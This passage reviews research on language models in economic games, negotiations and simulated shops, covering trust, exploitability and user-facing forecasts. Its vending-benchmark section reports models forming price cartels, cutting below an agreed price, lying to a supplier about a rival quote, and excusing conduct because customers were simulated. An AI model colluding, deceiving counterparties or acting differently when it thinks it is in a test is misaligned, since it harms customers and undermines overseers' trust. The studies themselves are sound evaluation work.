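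Critics have mostly questioned what this success means. Much of the argument in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concerns the two-step task, in which a player makes two linked choices in search of a reward. Some people plan ahead, and others repeat whatever earned a reward last time. On this task, Centaur gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 60%. When it plays the task by itself, it reproduces the human mix of planners and repeaters. The critics object that a model can match people's behaviour this way without having the same mental limits.

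*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and that the same method would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that didn't come from people. The critics anticipate the reply that a model which predicts people well is still very good, even without a mechanism.

This reply is largely sufficient for a proposer deciding what to offer, because she needs an acceptance rate, not an explanation of how responders think. The criticism matters more when the rules of a game change. If a model has learned only which choices tend to go together, researchers have no reason to expect the same patterns under new rules, so they have to check its predictions in each new kind of game.

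Lu and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on the calculated best moves of two imaginary players, one selfish and one who asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This training made the copies' own play more consistent but gave them no new information about real people.

### Type vectors

Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, described a person with a few numbers. They told GPT-4.1 that it was, for example, a player with "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and then gave it the instructions of a game. Five traits at five levels each make 3,125 possible types. They recorded how each type played ten roles in classic games, including the dictator, both roles in the ultimatum and trust games, and the guessing game. They then looked for the mixture of types that best reproduced the choices of 78,657 people on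 the MobLab platform.

When GPT-4.1 was not assigned a player type, it concentrated on one or two choices in most games. Mixtures of types based on three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) reproduced most of the variation in human choices. But the researchers fitted a separate mixture to the human results for each game, so this doesn't show that the method can predict a population's choices, only that it can describe them once they are known.

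They tested prediction on people who had played at least five roles. For each person, they left out one game, found the type that best matched the person's choices in the others, and had GPT-4.1 play the missing game as that type. For comparison, they trained a conventional machine-learning model on other people's choices in the missing game. The table gives each method's average error as a multiple of that model's error.

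| Prediction | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning model trained on the missing game | 1.00 |
| Best-fitting type | 1.11 |
| Choice of a randomly drawn person | 1.43 |
| Random guess | 1.73 |

The types improved on copying a random person by about three-quarters as much as the machine-learning model did, without using any human data from the missing game. Of the corrections tested on economic games here, this one has the best evidence of carrying over to a game it wasn't fitted to.

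This result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, however. For each missing game, Jackson and colleagues report accuracy with the number of traits that worked best, which a forecaster facing a new game wouldn't know in advance. The missing games were also classics that GPT-4.1 had probably read about. Many of the human players were students in classrooms who weren't playing for money. For 448 of the 1,734 people whom the researchers tried to match across games, every type missed the person's choices by more than 10% of the possible range, on average.

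A good fit also doesn't prove that the traits mean what their names suggest. Even irrelevant traits, such as a fondness for the smell of old books, improved the match to individuals, because any change in the prompt produces some variety to choose from. The improvement soon levelled off as the researchers added more irrelevant traits, and combinations of two or more economic traits fitted people better.

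The method needs several of a person's past choices, which nobody has for a stranger in a one-shot anonymous game. A forecaster could instead estimate the mix of types in a population from its choices in familiar games, then use that mix to predict play in a new game. Jackson and colleagues didn't test this, so it isn't known how accurately the method predicts how a group of strangers will play an unfamiliar game.

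## How players that expect fairness can be exploited

Even the best of these corrections leaves some error in a model's predictions. An error costs a player money only when it changes what the player does, so some large errors cost nothing.

### From a wrong expectation to a loss

Exploitability is how much a player loses to an opponent who takes advantage of its habits or mistaken expectations. Suppose an investor in the trust game has 10 units, sends *x* of them and gets back a share *r* of the tripled amount. The investor ends with

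10 − *x* + 3*rx* = 10 + (3*r* − 1)*x*

Sending money therefore pays only if more than a third comes back. An investor who cares only about money and expects 45% back should send everything, for an expected total of 13.5. The table compares this investor with one who expects 30% back and so keeps the money.

| Investor expects | Sends | Ends with, if 0% comes back | If 30% | If 37% | If 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
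| 45% | 10 | 0 | 9 | 11.1 | 13.5 |
| 30% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the trustee returns 30%, the optimist loses one unit compared with sending nothing. At the human average return of 37%, the optimist's forecast is wrong, but sending the money is still more profitable than keeping it. The optimist is at risk from trustees who return less than average, especially one who knows that the investor is optimistic. In a one-shot anonymous game, that trustee can keep all 30 units.

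Optimism about people can lead a player to defect. GPT-4, for example, predicts that people cooperate even with defectors, and a selfish first mover who believed this would defect. An investor who enjoys giving, or who does whatever the trustee asks, can lose the same 10 units while expecting nothing back, so a loss doesn't prove that a player was too optimistic. Players can also lose money when nobody is trying to exploit them, as models do when they make over-generous ultimatum offers. To blame a loss on a mistaken expectation, researchers have to know what the player expected and whether a correct forecast would have changed its move.

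### A lone cooperator among five diners

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models rely on each other's announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and, after seeing all the announcements, chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it had announced.

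The largest losses came in the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner $10 worth of pleasure and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 worth and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, but only $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. However, a diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gains $5 of pleasure and pays only a fifth of the extra $6, or $1.20. Switching therefore earns that diner $3.80 more in a single round, whatever the others order.

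The table gives average earnings per round when one agent used a different model from the other four.

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick with GPT-5.2, Llama announcing first | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| The same, Llama announcing last | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with Claude Opus 4.6, Llama announcing first | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| The same, Llama announcing last | −0.10 | 2.67 |
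| Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. When the others announced that they would order cheap, Llama ordered cheap too, and the others then ordered expensive. The averages for the groups in which Llama announced first fit this account well, since they are what one would expect if the others always ordered expensive and Llama ordered cheap in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Each cheap order cost Llama $3.80 and earned each of the others an extra $1.20. The gap between Llama and the others appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

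Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT had no such gap, because both models placed expensive orders every time. At first, they announced cheap orders about nine times out of ten. By the fourth round, they announced their expensive orders truthfully. As they learned to predict each other, their trust in each other, rated from 1 to 5, rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, even though their orders were no kinder than before.

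It is less clear that Llama lost because it expected the others to be honest. Even if it believed every announcement, ordering cheap was still the less profitable move in that round, and Llama had been prompted to maximise its own outcome. A mistaken expectation could explain the loss only if Llama also preferred to cooperate with players who cooperate, or was cooperating to improve its outcome in later rounds.

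Llama's behaviour among copies of itself also counts against the explanation that it simply trusts announcements. These copies almost always announced expensive orders and then placed cheap ones, which earned each $2.99, and they rated their trust in one another at only 1.07. When two Llamas joined three GPT agents, the Llamas earned $2.85 more than the GPT agents, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. In the other five games, the gaps were mostly smaller or didn't consistently favour one model. The study shows that the other models profited from Llama's habits in one game, but it doesn't establish what Llama expected of them.

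### Bargaining with people

In O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues' *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), people and models bargained in a game based on Risk. Four players, each with a secret objective, fought over 12 territories and could make private, non-binding deals. Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then ran AI-only games from the same starting positions with a mix of six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

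The models were easier to bargain with than people. They accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, while people accepted 56.3%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also made an average of 0.38 promises per deal to send troops to help an opponent, six times the human rate. People won 41.5% of their games, while the mixed group of models won 22.0% from the same positions.

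In O'Neill and colleagues' study, people kept 65.4% of their agreements and the mixed models kept 70.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 77.7%, was clearly more reliable than people. These results only partly support the paper's description of people as significantly less reliable partners. A model that expected its partners to keep their word would have been wrong about a third of the time with people and nearly as often with the mixed models.

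Changing one player's prompt gave better evidence that the models could be exploited. When the researchers told one agent to deceive others where necessary, its win rate against the other models rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, and the share of agreements it kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%. But agents told to demand better deals, or to ask for more military support, each won 30.9% of games. A rival could therefore gain nearly as much from its opponents' readiness to agree as from their willingness to believe lies.

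Agreeing quickly isn't always a weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 79.8% of deals without a counteroffer, more than the mixed models, and won about as often as people. It also sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, so it may have accepted some deals without intending to keep them. O'Neill and colleagues didn't ask players how likely they thought a partner was to honour a deal, so the results can't distinguish players that trusted their partners from players that were just agreeable.

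### A shop that gave things away

Models can lose money outside games. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran at a loss for about a month in 2025, despite instructions to make a profit. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees, over Slack.

Customers persuaded the model to give them many discount codes, and it gave some products away, including a tungsten cube. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

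The model's compliance explains these losses better than a mistaken expectation of fairness does. A discount is an immediate loss, and nothing in the account suggests the model expected customers to repay the favour later. Anthropic tentatively blames training that made the model too willing to grant requests. Other losses didn't involve predicting people. The model priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't checked what they cost, and it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15.

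Anthropic's later *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools and an AI manager. The shop's finances improved, and it rarely lost money in a week. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. The same model acted as both shopkeeper and manager, which probably explains why the manager was nearly as accommodating.

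One incident in this phase does involve a mistaken belief about someone's honesty. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed that their entire part of the company had voted for one option, and the shop's model accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the manager with choosing one and declared that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Anthropic's team had to reverse the decision. More accurate expectations about people would have helped the model consider that the employee might be joking or lying. Such expectations would have done little to stop the discounts, since a model that grants every request will give money away even if it predicts customers perfectly.

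Anthropic found that fixed procedures helped more than pressure from the manager. The model had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A tool for creating payment links also let it collect the money before ordering a product, so it didn't have to predict whether the customer would pay.

### How quickly models react to betrayal

A player who expects too much fairness can limit its losses by no longer cooperating after the other player defects. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) measured how models react in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 points and the cooperator earned none. The researchers asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible result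 of the previous round.

Four of the five models always cooperated in the opening round, and the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, cooperated 41 times. After cooperating with a player who defected, every model except Llama 3.3 70B defected in all 50 trials. Llama cooperated again in 13 trials.

Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to learn quickly from betrayal, but it did not stay cautious. It always defected after being betrayed, but once both players had defected, it always offered to cooperate again. Against an opponent who defects every time, it would alternate between earning nothing and earning 1 point, while a player who also defected every time would earn 1 point per round. The next table applies the published response rates to a long game against such an opponent.

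| Model | Cooperates after a betrayal | Cooperates after mutual defection | Model earns per round | Defector earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 0.57 | 2.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 0.70 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this calculation, Claude loses slightly more to a constant defector than Llama does, even though Llama sometimes cooperates right after being betrayed. Only GPT-4o limits its loss to the first round. These rates come from prompts that described only one previous round, so a model that could see a long record of defection might stop offering to cooperate.

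Pal and colleagues had the models play each other with the whole history visible and told them the game would last exactly ten rounds. Only GPT-5 defected in the final round, and its opponents, which cooperated, earned nothing in that round. Wrongly predicting GPT-5's move can't explain their mistake, because defecting in a known last round earns more whatever the other player does.

Evidence on whether models adapt faster than people is weak. In Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani's *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the best model took 3.7 rounds to adjust after an opponent changed strategy mid-game, while people took 5.4. However, only ten people took part, and the paper's introduction contradicts these results, stating that people adapted faster.

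Some newer models give opponents less to exploit. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models, large and small, consistently defected in four one-shot games. In its version of the trust game, both players choose at once. An investor who invests earns 10 points if the trustee shares and nothing if not, while one who keeps the money earns 6 points if the trustee shares and 4 if not. Investing earns more on average only if the chance of sharing is above 50%. A model that never invests can't be betrayed, but it forgoes 4 points whenever the trustee would have shared.

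Tewolde and colleagues also tested rule changes that make cooperation safer. The most effective were contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on their moves, and mediators, which choose moves for the players who delegate to them. Repeated play was much less effective when partners kept changing. Contracts and mediators protect a player by making the result depend less on an accurate forecast of the other players' moves.

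### What a longer memory changes

A longer record of past moves can stop two players from cooperating again after a few defections, although it should also help a player recognise an unreliable partner. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

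In the trust game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 51.2% of its moves when it could see two past rounds, but in only 9.5% when it could see 80, and its reward fell by about 40%. With a long memory, an early defection and the retaliation it provoked stay in the prompt for many rounds, and the players keep responding to them.

The content of the record matters more than its length. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. This helps players stuck in retaliation, but it also suggests that someone who could falsify the record might exploit a wary model by persuading it to cooperate again.

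In another pairing, one player could see two rounds and the other could see 80. In the trust game, the short-memory version of Llama 4 Scout cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its long-memory partner. The short memory made it more forgiving, but also led it to cooperate with a partner that often didn't cooperate in return.

Liu and colleagues reversed the decline by training Mistral 7B on reasoning that focused on long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 34.8% to 100%. Full cooperation is ideal when the partner is a copy with the same training. But if the model cooperated just as readily with a partner that always defects, the training would make it very easy to exploit.

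### When a user acts on the forecast

A model that overestimates fairness can also lose its user money. In the trust game, a user who sends everything because a chatbot said to expect 45% back takes the same risk as the optimistic investor. That forecast is less than 12 percentage points above the break-even rate. GPT-4 overestimated giving in the dictator game by 11.8 points on average, and an error of that size here would turn the expected profit into a small loss.

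Forecasts that overestimate giving can mislead a user even when nobody behaves badly. Someone who budgeted for donations using GPT-4's forecasts for the dictator game would expect about 39% more money than people gave in those experiments. The people who gave less than predicted wouldn't know that anyone had counted on more.

The user also lacks the protection of a repeated game. When a model plays for itself, the next round's prompt includes any betrayal, and the model can respond to it. A chatbot that has answered one question usually isn't told how the investment turned out, and may give the next user the same forecast. The user can compensate by working out the break-even rate and checking how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the decision. None of the experiments described here had people risk money on a model's forecast, so it isn't known how often users would follow one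 or how much they would lose.

### When generous expectations pay

Expecting fairness can also be profitable, because a player who starts by cooperating gives others a reason to cooperate in return. The Llama agents that lost money to GPT and Claude in the diner's dilemma earned $2.99 each among themselves. Agents in all-GPT or all-Claude groups earned $2.00 each, because they always or almost always ordered the expensive dish.

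In a repeated game, trust can be worthwhile even if most opponents are selfish. Take ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma that Pal and colleagues used, and a player who cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for good. This player earns 30 points against someone with the same strategy and 9 against someone who always defects. A player who defects from the start earns 14 and 10. If a fraction *f* of opponents use the cooperative strategy and the rest always defect, starting with cooperation earns more when

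30*f* + 9(1 − *f*) > 14*f* + 10(1 − *f*)

This holds when *f* is above 1/17, or about 6%, so a player who overestimates the number of cooperators usually still makes the right opening move. A strategy as forgiving as Claude Sonnet 4's earns only 5 points in ten rounds against a constant defector, so it is worthwhile only if at least about 24% of opponents are cooperative. In a one-round game, cooperating never earns more than defecting, whatever the share of cooperators.

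Pal and colleagues found that forgiveness did very well in 15 tournaments between five language models' strategies. Claude's won 12, or 11 when strategies didn't also play against copies of themselves, but the other strategies mostly cooperated too. When the researchers added the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" to the prompt, all five models switched to defecting almost every time. A forgiving player can't see its opponent's prompt, so it would learn that it was being exploited only by losing points.

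## How models can exploit people and other models

A model can also profit at the expense of the people and models it deals with. It might accurately predict the least someone will accept and offer exactly that. It might wrongly predict that people will stay kind however it treats them, and so treat them badly. Or its user might tell it to maximise profit, and it might then use an otherwise harmless forecast to exploit others.

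An accurate forecast is most useful when it predicts one person's behavior rather than a group's. For example, the ten invented responders had acceptance thresholds averaging $3 out of $10. A proposer who knows only the group's distribution does best to offer everyone $5. A proposer who knew each person's threshold could offer exactly that amount and keep $7 on average. Nobody would refuse, and the ten responders would get $30 in total instead of $50. None of the experiments described here had a model set offers this way. Jackson and colleagues' type vectors come closest to providing the necessary forecasts, but they require several of a person's past choices.

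GPT-4's forecasts in the sequential prisoner's dilemma are an example of the mistaken belief, since they made defection look far more profitable than cooperation. A first mover who defected because of them would cut the real second movers' average earnings from 40.6 points to 9.2 and gain nothing, because people rarely cooperate after the first mover defects. GPT-4 itself mostly cooperated, so the study is evidence that models can hold this belief, but not that they exploit anyone because of it.

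The best-controlled evidence for the effect of instructions is Pal and colleagues' finding that one added sentence turned five mostly cooperative models into defectors.

### What people expect of models

How easily a model can exploit people depends partly on how guarded they are. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize, first against other students and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the chatbots, and the share of students who chose 0, the Nash equilibrium, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

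Practice may explain some of this drop, because the games against people always came first. In one of the four sessions, the students played the matching game against people before any other game. With that session excluded, the difference in average guesses shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the chatbots, six explained that a chatbot could reason its way to that answer. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing 0, so that all three players would share the prize. This is odd, because the prize in this game doesn't grow when players share it. Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the shift towards 0 mainly to the strongest strategic reasoners, but their paper is inconsistent about how many of the 11 were in that group. One passage implies four, and another implies at least six.

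Both chatbots actually chose 50. Any lower number beats two guesses of 50, so the students who overestimated the chatbots lost nothing by doing so. Even a guess of 0 wins, because it makes the average 33 and the target 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

Players lose more by being cautious in games where they can gain by trusting each other. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Fabian Dvorak and three colleagues with over 3,000 online participants, mostly in Britain. The participants played five games for real money, including the ultimatum game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In each pair, one player either could or had to let ChatGPT decide.

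When people knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other player, they offered less, trusted less and cooperated less, because they expected it to be selfish. Niszczota and Antoniou note that people also demanded more before they would accept an offer in the ultimatum game. ChatGPT's choices were mostly generous, so people's caution caused most of the losses. The exception was a game in which both players had to pick the same item from a list, where ChatGPT rarely chose the popular answer. When people weren't sure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they behaved as they did with a person.

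These participants expected a model to be selfish, while four of Barak and Costa-Gomes's students expected it to cooperate. The larger study is a better guide to how much people will trust a model, because it used games in which players can gain by trusting.

Different standards for people and models may partly explain this caution. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 British adults to rate how appropriate each possible split of £10 was in the dictator game, when either a person or a language model acting for that person made it. They paid participants for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of. Participants rated an even split highest in both cases, but they rated the model's choice lower than the same choice by a person for every gift up to £7. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was about 0.2 for gifts of £4 and £5.

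In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They found it more acceptable to reject a model's offer than a person's, but the difference was reliable only for offers of more than half the total. Who made the offer made no clear difference for low offers, which responders can reject to defend themselves against exploitation. Participants also found it as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to reject one. The experiment asked what players should do, so it didn't measure what people predict a model will do.

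### Why hiding a model pays

These reactions give people a reason to hide that they use a model. Participants in Dvorak's study let ChatGPT decide for them about 40% of the time, and more often when the other player wouldn't find out. Independent judges couldn't tell ChatGPT's choices from people's by looking at the amounts, but they could when they read short written justifications.

Suppose an investor in the trust game sends $5 to a trustee who seems to be a person, but only $2 (an invented figure) to one who openly uses a model. The game triples the money, so the trustee has $15 if the model stays hidden and $6 if it doesn't. A trustee who returns the usual 37% keeps $9.45 with the model hidden and $3.78 with it disclosed. Users who return the usual share therefore earn more by hiding the model, as do those who plan to keep everything, so an investor who discovers a hidden model can't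 tell which kind of user they face.

Ordinary trust leaves little room for abuse. At the human average, each dollar an investor sends brings back $1.11. If a share *e* of trustees were hidden models that kept everything, and the rest still returned 37%, each dollar would bring back

1.11 × (1 − *e*)

This falls below a dollar once *e* passes about 10%. Investors who couldn't spot the models would then lose money on average if they trusted people as much as they do now.

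In Dvorak's study, ChatGPT didn't abuse anyone's trust. But people don't lower their trust when they only suspect they are dealing with a model, so a user could tell a hidden model to maximise profit, and people would be no more guarded with it than with a person.

### Stronger and weaker negotiators

The clearest evidence of gains at others' expense comes from negotiations between two models. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each person had $100 to spend, and the agents closed deals without asking for approval. Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees exchanged real goods based on only one run, in which everyone had Opus.

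On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. An item's price could differ by about $5, a quarter of the average price of $20, depending on which side had the stronger model. In one case, the same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. These gains came at the other side's expense, because changing the price only moves money between the buyer and the seller.

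The people on the losing side didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Opus may have won better prices because it predicted more accurately what the other side would accept. But Anthropic didn't ask the agents for forecasts, and Opus sometimes just started with a higher asking price. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and sold it for $35.

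Instructions to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from setting higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for them didn't pay less. The agents were trading among colleagues in a friendly market, and such instructions may have more effect between companies.

Evidence that models outbargain people is much weaker. In the Risk-like game that O'Neill and colleagues studied, people won nearly twice as often as the mixed models did from the same positions.

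### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, studies what models do when their task is to make money. In its Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed reports that the models are told their rivals are AI systems, but not which ones.

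A round in July 2026 included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. If the three machines would otherwise have split the customers equally, and every customer now bought the cheapest drink, Sol's profit per customer in the market would have risen from about 22 cents to 64 cents.

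This is the most vivid example of a profit goal leading a model to use its forecast of others' behavior to its own advantage. The plan depended on the rivals keeping to the agreed price for a while, which Sol's own proposal made easier to predict. It did not require them to stay kind whatever Sol did. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Much else happened in this single round, so the price cut may have contributed little to the result.

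Price agreements that hold cost customers money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor.

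These tactics didn't reliably improve performance. Fable 5 finished last in the Arena, behind both models that colluded less. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and performed worse. One predecessor, Opus 4.6, had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and sold them chocolate bars at a large markup when they badly needed stock, as Futurism reports.

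Andon Labs gave the models the goal of maximising their money and didn't ask them to deceive anyone. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, argues that an ordinary business goal can make misconduct attractive because misconduct can be profitable, as when someone gets away with tax fraud (talk summarised in AI Engineer, 2026). But GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had the same goal and behaved very differently, so the goal can't be the whole cause. To measure how much the goal contributes, researchers would have to run the same model with a milder goal. Fable 5 also sometimes justified its choices by pointing out that the customers were simulated, so it might treat real customers better.

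### When one player ends cooperation

A player can also destroy cooperation without gaining from it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had different models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. When the three larger models answered without reasoning, they cooperated with each other in every round. But when any of them played Llama 3 8B, which plays close to the Nash equilibrium, the two models cooperated with each other in only about two of the 50 rounds.

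Llama 3 8B did poorly as a result. The payoffs were the same as in Pal and colleagues' games. If the partner cooperates for two rounds and then always defects, a constant defector ends with 58 points and the partner with 48. Each would have earned 150 if both had cooperated throughout.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the effect as contagious and as a collapse in mixed populations, but they tested only pairs. In a group of five playing in pairs, one defector would disrupt cooperation in four of the ten pairings, and the other six could continue cooperating. The damage could spread further when everyone pays into a common pot, because players can't withhold contributions from the defector without withholding them from everyone else. The collapse was also less consistent when the models reasoned step by step.

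### Safeguards

Dvorak's study shows that people are more guarded when they are told a model is making the decisions, but this caution leaves everyone worse off when the model is generous. The study didn't include a model instructed to exploit people, so it can't show how much the same caution would protect them. Disclosing that a model is deciding also doesn't reveal what its user told it to do.

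Disclosure rules may also be hard to enforce. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) found that people give up money to punish others who relied on a language model for a task, and that they punish heavier reliance more. They also punished people who said they hadn't used a model more harshly than people who actually hadn't. Honest users therefore have a reason to hide their use, and people who don't use a model may not be believed.

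The case for testing models against varied opponents is stronger. If Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had tested the larger models only against copies of themselves, they would have seen only cooperation. In the five Arena runs with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 joined cartels only when Fable 5 proposed them, so how much it colluded there depended on its opponents. Rankings can also change. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 led the table for models running a machine alone, with an average balance of $11,182, but came second to GPT-5.6 Sol in the July round. Such tests can expose a habit before release, as they would have exposed Llama's losses to other models in the diner's dilemma, but they don't remove the habit. A model that recognises a simulation may also behave differently outside it.

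Developers can also restrict how agents bargain. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), pairs of small Llama models divided two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. The agents either negotiated freely, used a fixed message format, or used that format with a program that checked each message before delivery. The program could block an offer that broke the rules, such as one that divided more units than were available.

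With the fixed format, all 30 negotiations in each condition ended in agreement, compared with roughly 93% to 97% of the free-form ones. Adding the checks made the results less variable, especially for the smaller model. But the study measured only the agents' joint gain, which can't be used to tell an even split from complete exploitation. The best division is worth 400 points, while splitting both goods evenly and giving everything to one agent are each worth 300.

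Albayaydh and Zhao also tested a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do, so a bidder gains nothing from predicting rivals' bids. In all 30 auctions with each model, the bidder who valued the item most won it. One model's winning bids equaled the bidder's true value every time, but the other's did so only once. Like the contracts and mediators that Tewolde and colleagues tested, these rules reduce the advantage of predicting others more accurately, though researchers have so far tested this auction only with small models.

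A simpler limit is a price that the agent may not cross. Participants in *Project Deal* gave their agents minimum prices, but Anthropic didn't test whether stricter minimums would have protected the people whom Haiku represented. If an owner forbids an agent to sell a bike for less than $60, the agent can't sell it for $38 even if it misjudges the buyer, but the owner may not sell the bike at all.
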